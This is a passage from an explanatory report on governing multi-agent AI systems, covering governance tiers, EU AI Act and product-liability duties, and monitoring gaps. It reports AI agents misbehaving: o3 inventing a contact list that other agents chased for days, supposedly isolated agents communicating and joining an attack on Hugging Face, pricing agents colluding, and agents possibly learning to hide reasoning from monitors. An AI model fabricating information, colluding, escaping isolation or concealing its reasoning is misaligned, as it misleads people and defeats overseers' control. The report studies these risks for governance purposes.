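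The central system could also cause several layers to fail together. Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers would be robust if they failed for largely unrelated reasons. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, all four miss one event in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that someone has captured the central registry and disabled three of the layers, the chance of missing an event rises to about 0.11%, 11 times as high.

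The proposal lists things to build and test, many of which do not exist yet. It suggests starting with narrow, controllable markets.

### One organisation in control

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) start from what companies can do now. They sort systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

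| Tier | Common rules | Typical failure | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | An error passes from agent to agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | Agents with competing goals collude or use up a shared resource | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Open environment | No rules bind everyone | One party poses as many, or a bad tool spreads errors | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only groups acting together |

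By mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted were mostly still in the first tier. They had not deliberately connected agents across departments, and their customer-facing systems usually passed work from one narrow agent to the next. But a company can leave the first tier without noticing. If a customer sends an AI agent to a company's chatbot built for people, the chatbot is dealing with an agent that the company does not control.

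Many failures in the first tier come from loose communication. In one example, an employee asks an assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without saying where the employee is or what class of ticket to buy. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to fill in a form, blank fields would prompt the booking agent to ask for the missing details, though the form would not catch a field filled in with the wrong city.

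False information can persist even among different models. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet searched for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different developers did not help, because the agents all relied on the same file.

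An organisation with authority over every agent can label files with their source, restrict what each agent may do and shut the agents down. It still has to make sure that shutting down one agent also stops any others it has started. A case involving one organisation's agents provides some evidence against Drexler's view that designers can keep collusion fragile. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

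### Shared rules between organisations

In the second tier, even a form may not be enough. Two companies can both have a "deadline" field, but one uses it for the day goods leave the warehouse and the other for the day they arrive. Each agent acts correctly by its own definition, but the goods are late. Shared definitions solve this, but every participant has to adopt them.

Mistakes also become harder to reverse when agents act for different organisations. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, the manager could cancel the order. Here the seller may already have set the goods aside, and the buyer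 has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its limit again before signing, and the marketplace could have given both sides a cooling-off period.

Some failures benefit the companies whose agents cause them. If several sellers tell their pricing agents to maximise profit, each agent may learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow price rises. Prices then climb even though the agents exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models, but the markets had few participants, who made repeated decisions that everyone could see, and Drexler said these features help collusion.

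Sellers have little reason to stop their agents from colluding on prices, so the marketplace has to look for collusion. Prices that rise together do not prove it, because all the sellers' costs may have risen. The marketplace could require sellers to share their agents' reasoning records, which might show an agent concluding that competing would reduce profits. But if it punished agents for such reasoning, they might learn to hide it instead of changing their behaviour.

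Agents can also exhaust a shared resource while each does its job properly. Suppose ten agents share 10,000 requests a day to a paid data service, and each could usefully make 2,000. If all ten work at the same speed, the requests run out halfway through the work. An agent that makes fewer requests only leaves more for the others, so the operator has to set quotas or charge for each request.

Ideally, the participants would test their agents together before any of this happens. No company can run such a test alone, because it cannot copy its competitors' agents into its own laboratory. It can invent substitutes, but the results are then only as reliable as its guesses about the real agents.

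### No shared rules

Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unfamiliar agent in an open environment as untrustworthy, however cooperative it seems. A company can then give its own agent a job so narrow that a hostile agent can do little harm, for example by letting it answer questions from a product catalogue but not issue refunds. Alternatively, it can build a more flexible agent that uses voluntary standards to check whom it is dealing with.

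The second design depends on services that barely exist. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person on average. A person can have many agents without committing fraud, but if 90 agents recommend a supplier, they may represent one person's opinion, so a reputation system that counts agents would be easy to manipulate.

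Agents also increasingly rely on tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An owner who checks an agent thoroughly may still get wrong answers from a tool that no person has reviewed.

Reid and colleagues identify several problems that no organisation can solve alone:

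- Identity: the technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites, shows that such a body can succeed. Withdrawing an identity is harder, because every agent that might rely on it has to find out.
- Emergency stops: a failure can spread across several companies' platforms, and none of them can halt the others. A company that stopped everything because of a false alarm might also be liable for the interruption.
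- Monitoring: no platform sits between all the agents, so nobody is in a position to notice that a small group is gaining unusual power.
- Shared experience: companies often discover failures internally and keep them quiet to protect their reputations, so others repeat them.

These problems are easier to solve before millions of agents depend on incompatible systems. But the companies best able to solve them now may each hope that their own system becomes the standard.

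### The Singapore principles

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that people largely agree on the broad aims. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from competing AI companies and from both American and Chinese institutions. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, which fit roughly into four practices that Reid and colleagues say are under strain.

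| Practice | Singapore principles | What is needed across organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who caused an outcome | Traceable identity, auditability | Identities and records that all sides can check |
| Deciding what an agent may do | Least privilege | Limits that still apply when one agent passes a task to another |
| Watching and intervening | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight | Readable messages, and a way to stop other organisations' agents |
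| Testing | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability | Joint tests |

Least privilege depends least on other organisations. A hospital, for example, can stop its own agent from changing prescriptions regardless of how other agents behave. Interruptibility depends on other organisations much more. The hospital can switch off its own agent, but if that agent has already hired another company's agent to order supplies, the orders may continue.

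The Singapore Consensus says that practice is less mature for multi-agent systems and their supply chains than for some other areas its principles cover, and that no single actor can make agents safe. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, companies need both better methods and stronger incentives to use the existing ones, and the law can provide some of those incentives.

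### An error in an emergency call

Suppose an ambulance service in the EU uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The integrator that sells the software rents a general-purpose language model from a model supplier and a speech translator from a component supplier. A caller says in Portuguese that her father cannot move his left arm. The speech translator renders this as "he can move his left arm", so the model ranks the call as non-urgent, and the ambulance arrives two hours late. The father has had a stroke, and the delay leaves him with lasting paralysis.

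The EU's AI Act lists software that sets priorities for emergency dispatch as high-risk. The integrator counts as the provider, and so has the main duties, because it sells the finished system under its own name. It must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The ambulance service, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor how the software works and assign competent people to oversee it.

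Suppliers have a narrower duty. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the integrator and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The translation supplier might have to disclose how often its product drops a negation on a noisy phone line. The agreement could also require it to pass on reports from other customers. The supplier could notice a pattern that individual customers would miss, for example if 50 ambulance services each saw one such error a year.

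The duties can move to someone else. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the ambulance service had bought a general office assistant and told it to rank emergency calls, the service would have become the provider.

The assistant's original provider would then have to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement is reasonable for a company that never meant its product for emergencies. But if many providers of general systems make the same statement, organisations that ignore it will take on all the duties without help from the original provider.

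If the translator is free and open-source, Article 25 does not require its developers to have a written agreement with the integrator. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says only that such developers should be encouraged to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. Article 25's exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so the publisher of an open-weight language model seems to need a written agreement with integrators it may not know about.

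These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

### Who compensates the patient

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply earlier, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The father would have to show that an earlier ambulance would probably have prevented his paralysis.

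Who is liable depends partly on how the error arose. The translator may simply have been defective. Or it may have marked the translation as uncertain, with instructions for a person to check such cases, but the integrator's software had no field for the warning and discarded it.

| Company | If the translator was defective | If the integrator discarded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Probably not liable, as the model ranked the text it received sensibly | Probably not liable |
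| Translation supplier | Liable, unless the translator is non-commercial open-source software | Probably not liable |
| Integrator | Liable | Liable |
| Ambulance service | Liable only under national law, for example if it was negligent | The same |

The integrator is liable in both cases because it sold the assembled product. If the translation supplier is also liable, liability is joint and several, so the father can claim the full amount from either company. If the supplier is a small company, the integrator may have agreed by contract not to recover the money from it, which the directive allows. Aguirre also proposes joint and several liability for the most dangerous AI systems.

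The father would also have a claim if neither company had done anything obviously wrong. Perhaps the translation supplier tested its product on clear recordings and the integrator tested the ranking on correct translations, but nobody tested noisy calls in Portuguese. The finished software still lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. A claim based on the finished software solves much of the problem that arose with the two medical programs, but only because one company, rather than the user, put this system together.

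An injured person may struggle to prove a claim because the companies hold the records. Courts can order the companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if they refuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect contributed to the harm, once the injured person has shown that this is likely. The AI Act's high-risk duties start later, so someone injured in early 2027 could bring a claim before the Act requires the integrator to keep the records that would help settle it.

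The directive excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If volunteers wrote the translator, the father could not claim from them under the directive, but he could still claim from the integrator that built it into a commercial product. The integrator therefore has a strong reason to test what it downloads. The exclusion depends on whether the activity is commercial, not on the licence, so a company that publishes open weights as part of its business may still be liable.

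Illinois's SB 315 applies at a different point in the chain, requiring audits of large AI developers. In this example, the audited company might be the model supplier, which was least responsible for the error. The audit would not reveal that the integrator had discarded a warning from another company's translator. But one flaw in a widely used model can affect hundreds of products, and an audit could find it before anyone is hurt. Liability and audits therefore cover different failures, and the assembled product still needs its own test.

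### Networks without a provider

These laws work best when one company chooses the parts and sells the result. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the roles in the AI Act. An agent that finds a translator in a public directory during a call has no time to negotiate a written agreement. An integrator could allow only suppliers it has already approved, which would keep responsibility clear but lose some of the flexibility that makes such networks attractive.

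Responsibility for the financial report is harder still to assign if agents A to D have four different owners. An investor who bought the report would normally seek compensation from the owner of agent A, the company he paid. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not losses from a bad investment, so he would have to rely on his contract or on national law. The owner of agent A might then try to recover what it paid him from the owner of agent C, if the records show which agent dropped the brackets and who owns it.

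Agents can cause harm together even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to the same energy company within minutes of a small price cut. The company raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier. The cycle repeats until a small supplier fails, even though each agent did what its owner wanted. Reid and colleagues list harm with no decisive contributor among the gaps that lawmakers would have to address.

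Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which holds a firm responsible as a single body instead of dividing the blame among its employees. The comparison is useful for a stable group of agents with a common owner. But a group that forms for one afternoon lacks a firm's registered name, assets and directors. Linking agents' identities to legal owners would show who took part, but not how much each owner should pay.

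Bonds and insurance could compensate victims without settling that question, if someone can make every agent's owner contribute. A $500 bond for each of 200 agents would cover only 1% of a $10 million loss. Insurance could cover more, but insurers need records of past failures to set their prices, and most companies still keep those records to themselves.
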